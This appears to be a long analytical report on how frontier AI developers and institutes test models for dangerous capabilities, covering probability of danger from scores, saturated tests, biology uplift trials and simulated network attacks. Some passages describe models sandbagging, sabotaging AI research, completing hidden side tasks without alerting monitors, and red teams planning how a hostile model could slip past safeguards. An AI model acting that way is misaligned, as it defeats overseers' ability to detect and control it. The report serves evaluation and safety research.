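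How good the elicitation has to be depends on whether the testers are worried about human misuse or about the model itself. If they fear misuse, they have to get more out of the model than attackers could. If they fear the model itself, Barnett and Thiergart point out that it may use abilities no human tester has discovered. Further training is the usual way to bring out abilities that a model is hiding, but it requires examples of good answers, and nobody can supply examples of a type of vulnerability that humans haven't found yet.

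Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current evaluation methods can't establish upper bounds. This seems right if an upper bound has to be certain, and it is a serious objection to relying on tests for models that may act against their developers. But a developer deciding about misuse only needs the probability that the model is dangerous to be low enough under the rule for false alarms and missed dangers.

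### How far a score changes the probability of danger

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that 10% of the models that a developer might build are dangerous, and that the developer tests them with an easy proxy task, such as a set of questions about laboratory work. Dangerous models nearly always do well, but 5% of them score low, perhaps because of poor elicitation. Among harmless models, 60% score low. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

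| | Low score | High score | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Harmless | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 545 | 455 | 1,000 |
| **Share that is dangerous** | **0.9%** | **21%** | **10%** |

A low score reduces the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 0.9%. A high score raises it only to about 21%, because 360 harmless models also score high.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which says how to update a probability on new evidence. The odds of danger start at 1 to 9. The developer multiplies them by the frequency of the score among dangerous models, divided by its frequency among harmless ones:

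- for a low score, 5% / 60% = 1/12, so the odds fall to 1 to 108
- for a high score, 95% / 40% ≈ 2.4, so the odds rise to about 2.4 to 9

This is why a low score on an easy proxy task can rule out a danger, but a high score can't confirm one. In the earlier example, where a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm and the threshold is 1%, the developer can only just justify releasing the model without further precautions after a low score. After a high score, it should take precautions, even though there is a 79% chance that the model is harmless.

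A very hard test, such as Righetti's trial with novices, works the other way round. Suppose that half of all dangerous models would pass it and only 1% of harmless ones. With the same starting point of 10%, a pass would raise the probability of danger to about 85%, but a failure would lower it only to about 5%, which is still too high for an unrestricted release under the same rule. OpenAI applied the safeguards for its High level to GPT-5.3-Codex even though the model had failed a hard test. Irregular, a security company, had given it a set of attacks with many stages and realistic constraints, and it solved none of them.

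The 0.9% figure depends heavily on the assumption that only 5% of dangerous models score low. If weak elicitation or sandbagging raised this to 25%, a low score would leave a 4.4% probability of danger. The result also depends on the share of models that are dangerous. If that share were half, as might become true of some later generation, a low score on the original test would leave a 7.7% probability. Nobody knows the real frequencies, because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous on which to try the tests. The calculation can therefore show how accurate a test would have to be to justify a release, but a developer can't use it to convert a score into a reliable probability of danger.

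Developers can make it less likely that a dangerous model scores low. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes. This mattered on one test of laboratory knowledge, where GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested versions from different stages of training and considered all their scores. Both practices make a low score stronger evidence that a model isn't dangerous, but they also make harmless models more likely to score high.

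### When a safety test is used up

A saturated benchmark can no longer rank models, but when a safety test saturates, the developer loses evidence that the model is safe. In the illustration above, if 95% of harmless models did well on the easy task, just like the dangerous ones, a high score would leave the probability of danger at its initial 10%. The developer would have no reason to think the model more dangerous than before, but couldn't use the score to bring that probability below the 1% line.

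Models can approach expert performance soon after a benchmark is released. Transformer notes that LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview could correct 75% of the errors in the benchmark's laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

A safety test can also stop being useful long before any model gets full marks. Anthropic has a set of small research tasks, some of them scaled-down versions of its own researchers' projects. It reasoned that a model that couldn't do most of them couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job, and it chose 0.6 as a cautious threshold below which it could confidently rule out that ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model scored 0.61 and that its predecessor had already scored 0.604. A benchmark with these scores would still have plenty of room to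 rank better models, but this test could no longer rule out the danger, because Anthropic had decided in advance only that higher scores would need closer scrutiny.

Some tests have one threshold for ruling a danger out and another for ruling it in. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as showing that a model didn't need its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, a score above 80% as showing that it did, and a score in between as requiring more evaluation. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one task and 90% on the other. In mid-2025, most developers were less explicit, and often published strong results on biology and hacking tests without explaining which results would have changed their conclusions.

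Opus 4.6 also solved nearly all the Cybench tasks when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic considered all its hacking tests saturated and wrote that it could no longer use them to track models' progress. Its staff still found difficult hacking tasks that the model couldn't do, but had no fixed test to measure how quickly later models caught up.

### Taking precautions without proof

A developer needs a default for cases where it can neither confirm nor rule out a danger. Anthropic's default is to apply the stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic explained that its policy requires a higher level of protection if a model has reached a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

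In 2025, Anthropic for the first time couldn't rule out that one of its models, Claude Opus 4, could give significant help with CBRN weapons to people with a basic technical education. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been far enough below this threshold for Anthropic's ordinary safeguards, which include training the model to refuse dangerous requests. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and that some outside red-teamers said it performed differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but it released the model with ASL-3 protections, which include separate AI models that watch conversations and block help with weapons, as well as stronger security against theft. It kept open the option of removing these protections if further tests showed that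 the model didn't need them. Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, was released with the ordinary safeguards.

The precaution had fairly small downsides. Anthropic expected the blocking system to stop some legitimate conversations and use a moderate amount of extra computing power. Holding the model back would have had far larger downsides, so justifying that would have required stronger evidence of danger.

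OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking in February 2026. Its earlier models had each failed at least one of its three tests. GPT-5.2-Codex hadn't been consistent enough, though OpenAI said at its release that it expected a model to reach the High level soon. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests and completed 80% of the network scenarios, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was at the High level, and it listed reasons for doubt, such as simulated networks that had no defenders to interrupt an attack and less clutter than real ones. But it couldn't rule the level out, so it treated the model as High and used the corresponding safeguards. It monitors conversations for risky hacking requests, and people who often make them have to verify their identity to keep full access. A month later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026),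 the company extended such safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time.

OpenAI could still use tests to rule out some dangers. It concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex was below the High level for improving AI systems, which it defines as the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. It based this on two tests that used its own software and past research problems.

A developer may classify a model as High because its testers saw the dangerous ability or because they could no longer show that the model lacked it, so outsiders can learn less from the classification than they might expect. Customers may overestimate the model if they read the label as a benchmark score, but people who dismiss it as mere caution may overlook how much evidence of safety the developer has lost.

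### A survey in place of a test

Anthropic ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6, also released in February 2026, could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely, but it did so after its automated tests for this ability had stopped working. The company had made this ability a danger threshold because it feared that such a model could speed up AI development so much that its methods of assessing and reducing risk would fall behind.

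Opus 4.6 did extremely well on most of the tests for this threshold. It made a program for training a small language model run 34 times faster, while an expert's solution had made it 4 times faster. On the code-optimization task, it made the code 190 times faster with Anthropic's usual harness and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. The model did miss a few targets. For example, it wrote a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language that passed 66% of the complex tests, when the target was 90%. Anthropic still decided that most of these tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out that the model had reached the threshold.

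Anthropic could have based an inability argument on one result. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. This was just under the 22.5 that Anthropic requires for a lower threshold, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Taken literally, this result meant that the model hadn't reached the lower threshold and so couldn't have reached the higher one. Anthropic sensibly didn't rest its decision on this, given how well the model had done on harder material.

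Instead, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, within three months, better tools and software could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given worrying answers. It reported that each of them had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

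METR examined this evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), after Anthropic had repeated the argument in a separate risk report. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question again. It found a bigger problem in the answer options, because the most reassuring one, "unlikely", was defined as a probability below 50%. Even 16 such answers would be compatible with a substantial risk. METR also thought that the survey's question about abilities "we don't expect to see" could have pushed people towards low estimates, and that contacting only the people with worrying answers could have biased the result.

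METR also questioned the necessity premise. A model could make AI progress dangerously fast without completely replacing a researcher. It might, for example, do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a relevant science. The evidence from use is persuasive, but a developer can't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

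The decision also had limited practical effect. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to give it ASL-3 security and make a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Anthropic explained that ruling out the threshold now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", and that it didn't want to rely on them alone. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the release but thought the system for deciding on it had broken down, though he considered every other company's system worse.

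In later releases, Anthropic also argued by comparing new models with existing ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded overall that the model didn't advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk.

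This argument is reasonable when a company releases a model weaker than an existing one, and it requires only a ranking, which benchmarks provide well. But a ranking by overall ability isn't enough, because a model could be weaker in general and stronger at one dangerous task. The comparison also doesn't work for the most capable model, which someone has to assess on its own.

### Whether fixed tests can still set an upper limit

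In April 2026, Lawrence Chan argued that fixed benchmarks are losing their ability to set upper limits on what frontier models can do. A year earlier, developers could still use scores to show what their models couldn't do. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do, and the tests Anthropic had used to rule out the next threshold for earlier models could no longer rule it out for this one. Chan expected that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark created in 2026 or before could rule out dangerous capabilities in a frontier model.

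Chan agrees that writing harder tasks would help, but he expects it to become steadily more expensive. Suppose METR added 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours and had two people attempt each one. These attempts alone would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the design work. A company that trains frontier models could afford this. Time is the more serious constraint, because models might master the tasks before the tasks are ready, as they did with many of the early ones in MirrorCode.

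Testers could also use problems that nobody has solved, such as open questions in mathematics. These are hard for models to outgrow, but each works only once because later models may see the solution in training, so testers would have to give each new batch to several models at the same time. Using such problems also weakens the first premise of the inability argument, because a model doesn't need to settle an open question in mathematics to break into a hospital's network.

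Developers could rely more on expert judgement. Anthropic expects to do so, and already uses specialists to assess biological risk. Its staff survey shows why this is difficult. People inside a company know the model best, but outsiders have reason to distrust their verdict, and independent forecasters may not know enough about the model. Larger samples and finer answer choices would fix some of METR's complaints about the survey, but not its complaint that people tend to be poor judges of how AI affects their own work. Uplift trials don't rely on opinion, but they can take months, and by then a developer may have released its next model.

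Outside assessors could also see a company's internal evidence and publish their conclusions. METR's review was an early attempt. Anthropic gave METR unpublished information about the survey and how staff used the model, and METR caught a claim that readers of the published report couldn't have known was misleading. However, METR finished the review more than two months after the model's release, and the agreement allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details. Chan considers this approach promising but immature, and points out that the public would still have to trust the assessors.

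The last reply is to rely on safeguards instead of arguing that models can't do harm. Chan told Transformer that the claim that a model can't do dangerous things then becomes the claim that it can't do them while people are watching it very closely. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research compared this to a bank, which assumes that some of its tellers are dishonest and makes it hard for them to steal. In a "control evaluation", a red team works out how a hostile model might get past the safeguards, and testers see whether the model can carry out the plan.

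Shlegeris predicted in the same article that inability arguments would fail over the next year. Several developers have since stopped relying on these arguments alone for biological weapons and hacking risks.

A developer that relies on safeguards still has to make an argument from inability. It must show that the model, or a person misusing it, can't get past the safeguards, and testers can support this only by trying and failing. But the testers might miss the best attack, and the model might hide what it can do. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.3-Codex an average of 0.88 out of 1 for its best attempts at sabotaging AI research, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on inability. Apollo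 had told the model to commit sabotage and didn't test whether it could avoid detection under realistic monitoring, so the result isn't evidence that the safeguards would fail.

A developer can at least improve its safeguards when a test reveals a weakness, whereas it can't easily make a finished model less capable. Chan's deeper worry is that all the other replies look for a reassuring answer. If models keep improving, accurate tests will at some point find that they are dangerous, and the developer would then have to show that its safeguards are good enough or not release the model.

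## From a test score to real harm in biology and cyberattack

Anyone who relies on a test to rule out a danger or check a safeguard assumes that it measures the right thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In an example from *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a model that does well on an intelligence test with high construct validity is in some sense intelligent, but a high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

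Benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations have to be valid for different claims. A biology benchmark has to track an ability, so that models with higher scores really are better at, say, spotting errors in laboratory instructions. A safety test usually has to track a change in what a particular person can bring about. For someone with a given amount of skill, time, money and equipment, that change is:

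**uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)**

The model's own test score is neither of these probabilities. A model that answers every question about a procedure correctly might greatly help a student who has a laboratory and is stuck on one step, but give no uplift to an expert who already knew the answers or a novice with no laboratory. If the threat is a model acting alone, evaluators instead need to know whether it can complete the harmful task by itself.

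### What the biology tests ask

In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed the biological-risk tests of eight AI developers. Three public question sets were the most common benchmarks:

| Test | What the questions ask | Results by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **WMDP** (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) | Multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry | Largely saturated |
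| **LAB-Bench** | Multiple-choice questions about research tasks, such as reading figures and correcting laboratory instructions | Largely saturated |
| **VCT** (Virology Capabilities Test) | Questions about what has gone wrong in difficult virology experiments, often with images | Experts 22.1%, OpenAI's o3 43.8% |

Epoch AI found that many WMDP questions read like a science quiz. This may be because WMDP was built to help researchers develop "unlearning", which removes hazardous knowledge from a model, rather than to measure practical skill. LAB-Bench is closer to real work, but Epoch AI doubts that its questions about laboratory instructions measure what an attacker would need. These questions use published instructions with mistakes added. Real mistakes may look different, and an attacker could read the correct published version.

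The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) were meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. Many depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. The format is also harder than ordinary multiple choice, because an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With five statements, random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a question with four options and one right answer. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

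Epoch AI considers VCT much more informative about biological risk than the other two. It also noticed that Anthropic's report on Claude 4 had called VCT saturated because models had passed the expert score. That was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8% and the test could still rank better models. However, a safety team could no longer use it to rule out that models had expert knowledge.

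A model that outscores experts on VCT can't necessarily replace them in the laboratory. The questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on, and the test doesn't measure steady hands or the ability to notice that a dish of cells looks unhealthy.

### What eight developers had published

Question sets like these made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI thinks developers use them partly because they are easy to run and allow comparisons between companies. These are advantages of a benchmark, but they don't make a test a better measure of danger.

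The amount of testing for biological risk varied widely. Anthropic described ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Meta mentioned tests of Llama 4 but gave almost no details. As far as Epoch AI could tell, the other four companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they tested their models for it.

The private tests were hard to interpret even when a company published the results. In one Anthropic trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The internet-only group scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that baseline, which taken literally is 125%. There may be a sensible explanation, such as a scale that goes above 100%, but Anthropic hadn't published the scale. Still, Anthropic was the only one of the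 eight companies to give clear thresholds for individual tests.

Some secrecy is reasonable, but Epoch AI points out that companies also left out harmless facts, such as the range of possible scores and how hard they tried to elicit the model's abilities. Outsiders can't judge construct validity without knowing what people had to do in the test.

Epoch AI also considered two reasons to doubt that language models make bioweapons much more likely. One is that laboratory work requires physical skills that people learn only by practice. The other is that attackers need equipment and premises that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Existing tests barely covered either obstacle. However, Epoch AI found that virologists didn't consider hand skills much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. It concluded that the evidence didn't show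 that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that the danger was plausible enough to justify Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4.

### Writing instructions and carrying them out

Two studies measured uplift directly and got very different numbers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by UK AISI (now the AI Security Institute), describes an experiment in which people without a scientific background wrote step-by-step laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with frontier models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

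UK AISI scores protocols written by AI on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that something essential is missing. It also had selected protocols tested in a laboratory to check that a good score meant the instructions could work. Ordinary question sets lack this direct test of construct validity. The test shows that some of the instructions are feasible, but not that the people who produced them could follow them.

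In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could do the physical lab work. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Half studied biological subjects. After giving participants four hours of training in using language models, they randomly assigned 77 to use both models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

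The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

This is close to the trial that Luca Righetti, one of the senior authors, had proposed. But participants used a fully equipped laboratory and chose materials from a list instead of buying their own equipment, so the results provide little evidence about how hard it is to set up a laboratory.

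The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days earlier.

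Because so few people finished, the researchers also measured how far each participant got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. In an analysis planned after the trial, they combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a success rate about a quarter lower with models to one more than twice as high.

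### Why the two results are compatible

Part of the difference between 4.7 and 1.42 arises because UK AISI reported a ratio of *odds* (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), whereas Hong and colleagues reported a ratio of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, their odds would have been 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 4.7 to 4, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate. UK AISI's summary doesn't give the actual rates, so nobody can convert its figure exactly.

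The units don't fully explain the difference. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the central laboratory tasks by 4.7, about 19 of the 77 people with models (25%) would have succeeded, but only four did. Any advantage models gave people in writing instructions didn't produce a comparable advantage in the laboratory.

Both results can be true, because someone can be much better at one step and still fail at the next. Suppose that models raise the share of people with a workable plan from 20% to 54%, but only one in ten of those people can carry it out. The share who finish would then rise from 2% to 5.4%. In groups the size of Hong and colleagues', one or two people would succeed without models and about four with them, a difference too small to detect. A test of planning therefore predicts harm only to the extent that planning is what holds people back.

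Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models that beat experts on benchmarks helped novices so little. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and an expert who reads the model's answer can notice when it is wrong. A novice may not know what to ask or which mistakes to look for. Models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells. But in a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA, models often recommended the wrong pieces, so participants with models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

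Forty percent of the people with access to models never showed the models a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows a physical technique better than a written answer. Over the eight weeks, people with access became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without it became more convinced that models would have helped them.

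People who used models more didn't do better at growing cells, but UK AISI says that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither comparison is strong evidence about the effect of using models more, because participants chose how much to use them. A keen participant might use a model often and also work harder, while a struggling one might keep asking it for help.

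### How much the laboratory trial can rule out

The trial had less statistical power than its designers intended. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the central tasks. Because so few people did, they calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, such as a rise in the success rate from about 7% to 12%.

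Scores on the trial's main measure were close to the lowest possible. The record of individual steps was more informative, for the same reason that evaluators add easier tasks to a hard dangerous-capability test. But it measures progress towards making a virus, and someone who completes only some of the steps has not caused any harm.

The estimate of 1.42 suggests that these models gave novices modest help. A cautious developer would also ask whether it could accept a 2.62-fold increase, the upper end of the interval. That depends on how many people might try and how often they would succeed without a model. An increase that large might be tolerable if almost nobody could succeed without a model, but alarming if many people were already close.

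The age of the models limits the trial more severely. At the start, participants had Anthropic's Claude 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others. They had GPT-5 for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. The trial can't show whether a later model would give fewer wrong recommendations or explain a physical technique better from a photograph.

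People may also get better at using models, and developers may connect models to equipment that does some of the manual work. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. They had switched off the filters that block dangerous biological requests, so the filters didn't cause the weak results. But they tested untrained people using ordinary chat models, not experienced biologists or software built for the task.

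A laboratory trial is slow but still useful, because it can show how much a benchmark exaggerates uplift. A single trial gives only one point of comparison, so researchers would need to run both on the same models several times to see whether higher scores went with greater uplift. Epoch AI suggested running such studies about every six months, since running one for every release might be too expensive.

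### A simulated attack on a company network

Tests of hacking ability can resemble the real activity much more closely. Attackers work mostly by typing commands into computers, and a tester can build a network, called a cyber range, from the same operating systems and services that companies use. The model's commands have the same effects there as on a real network with the same configuration.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus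 4.6.

Mythos also solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level "capture the flag" tasks. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. Like Cybench's tasks, they test one skill at a time, whereas on the range the model had to decide what to do next, carry information from one computer to another, and recover from mistakes over a long operation.

A completion rate of 30% requires high reliability on each step. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model would need about a 96% chance of success on each one to finish 30% of the time, because 0.96^32 is roughly 0.3. At 90% per step, it would finish only about 3% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry one, but the calculation shows why 30% on the whole attack is a much stronger result than 30% on a set of short puzzles.

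The result was the first to show that a model could carry out the whole attack, and an attacker who can try again doesn't need a high success rate. But ten attempts are too few to rank models reliably. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. If both versions had the same 45% chance of finishing, their results would still differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, which doesn't show that it was exactly as good as the earlier Mythos.

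A second range, "Cooling Tower", involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos failed it, but UK AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking operational technology, because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The original score of zero was a valid result for the whole range, but it would have been a poor measure of the model's ability to attack operational technology.

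### What the network lacked

"The Last Ones" is easier than many real targets. It has no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. UK AISI therefore limited its claim about Mythos to small, poorly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

UK AISI and SpecterOps, an American security company, then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. They strengthened its security and didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one further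 run lost to an unrelated technical fault.

Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability on this particular network. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost per successful run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so repeating the attack would cost little.

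The test was still not a complete copy of a real attack:

- **Starting point.** A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no login details.
- **Defence.** Automated software protected individual computers, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- **Network.** It was small, had no real users or cloud services, and lacked one of the usual Windows protections because that didn't work in the simulation.
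- **Safeguards.** UK AISI disabled the models' own safeguards against hacking requests.

Some of these differences made the attack easier than it would be in practice, but the test may also have understated what the models could do. UK AISI thinks better software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This fairly describes the models' ability on the range, but an attacker on a real network might do worse because security staff might notice and stop the attack.

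Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He says the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, and that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The result could therefore overstate the danger to a bank with a good security team and understate it for a company with outdated software and nobody monitoring for attacks.

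UK AISI plans to test models from both outside and inside the network, which would measure the ability to get in separately from the ability to take over afterwards. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes ranges in which AI defenders watch for intrusions and strengthen the network during the attack. In its tests on fixed ranges, attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time, depending on the scenario.

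An active defender makes the test more realistic but can make scores harder to compare over time. If a new attacking model faces a new defending model, the attacker's score could fall even though its ability has risen. Testers would have to keep an old defender for comparison to measure progress. To estimate current danger, they should use the kind of defence that likely victims have, which may differ from both the best available and the one in last year's test.

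Even a perfect range of this sort would measure only how well models attack on their own. UK AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which would require a comparison group, as in the biology trial.

### Faults in ordinary benchmarks

Standard capability benchmarks also have validity problems. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. It warns that weak links between the tasks and the ability they are supposed to measure can lead to poorly supported claims, misdirected research and bad policy. It gives benchmark designers a checklist covering the evidence they should provide that a test measures what its name suggests.

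A test can also measure the right ability badly. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

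Those 138 problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems were faulty. A programmer who solved every problem correctly could score as low as 84% if the tests rejected valid but unexpected solutions.

How much a fault matters depends on the use of the score:

| Fault | For ranking models | For deciding whether a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests that reject correct answers** | Minor if they affect all models equally | Serious, because a dangerous model may seem unable to do the task |
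| **Answers in the training data** | Serious if some models saw them and others didn't | Can cause a false alarm, and makes success poor evidence of real ability |
| **Missing obstacles, such as laboratory work or defenders** | Minor if they wouldn't change the order of the models | Serious, because a high score exaggerates what someone could do |
| **No comparison with people working without the model** | Irrelevant | Serious when the threat is help to a person, because nobody can tell how much the model adds |
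| **Too few attempts** | Serious when models are close | Minor after a clear success, but serious after a failure |

A small fault in an evaluation can matter when a developer wants to rule out a danger. On Anthropic's evaluation with 45 harder SWE-bench Verified problems, Opus 4.6 was less than two problems short of the threshold. If the tests for two of those problems had rejected correct solutions every time, the model's true score would have been above the threshold. A fault that small would hardly matter on a leaderboard if it lowered every model's score equally.

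## Whether the two kinds of test can be combined

Developers and safety institutes would save a lot of work if they could use one set of tests both to rank models and to detect dangerous abilities. They could use the same tasks for both purposes, use scores on an ordinary benchmark to decide when a model needs safety testing, put every test on one scale, or predict dangerous abilities from general ones. Sharing tasks already works fairly well. Prediction is the option with the least evidence to support it.

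### One set of tasks, two reports

In a hypothetical example, testers give two models a suite of 40 hacking tasks, with 10 attempts at each task. Twenty of the tasks are routine and 12 are harder. The remaining eight come from a threat model and cover a step that usually stops attackers, such as moving to a second computer without its password. The results below are invented.

| Successful attempts | Model A | Model B |
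|---|---|---|
| 20 routine tasks | 180 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| 12 harder tasks | 60 of 120 | 48 of 120 |
| 8 blocking tasks | 0 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| **Benchmark score** | **60%** | **51%** |
| **Blocking tasks after elicitation** | **0 of 80** | **32 of 80** |

For the benchmark report, the testers fix the prompt, tools and budget, then average the scores from all 400 attempts. Model A's average is nine points higher.

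For the safety report, they ignore the average and look only at the eight blocking tasks. They improve the harness, remove refusals and rerun the tasks. Model B now succeeds in 40% of its attempts, so it can often do the step that attackers find hardest. Model A still fails every time. With no successes in 80 attempts, the 95% upper limit on its average success rate across the eight tasks is about 3.7%. For any single task, with only 10 attempts, the limit is 26%.

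The model that ranks lower on the leaderboard is therefore the more worrying one. The testers had already written and checked the tasks, so the safety report needed only elicitation and 80 extra attempts per model. But they have to choose the blocking tasks before they see any results, and keep tasks that no model can do yet, which someone building only a leaderboard might drop.

An uplift trial can also share its tasks with a benchmark. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend giving the same tasks to people working alone, to the AI alone and to people working with the AI. The AI's result alone is in effect a benchmark score, and the uplift is the difference between people's scores with and without the AI. If the AI does just as well alone as with a person, the participants may only be passing on its answers.

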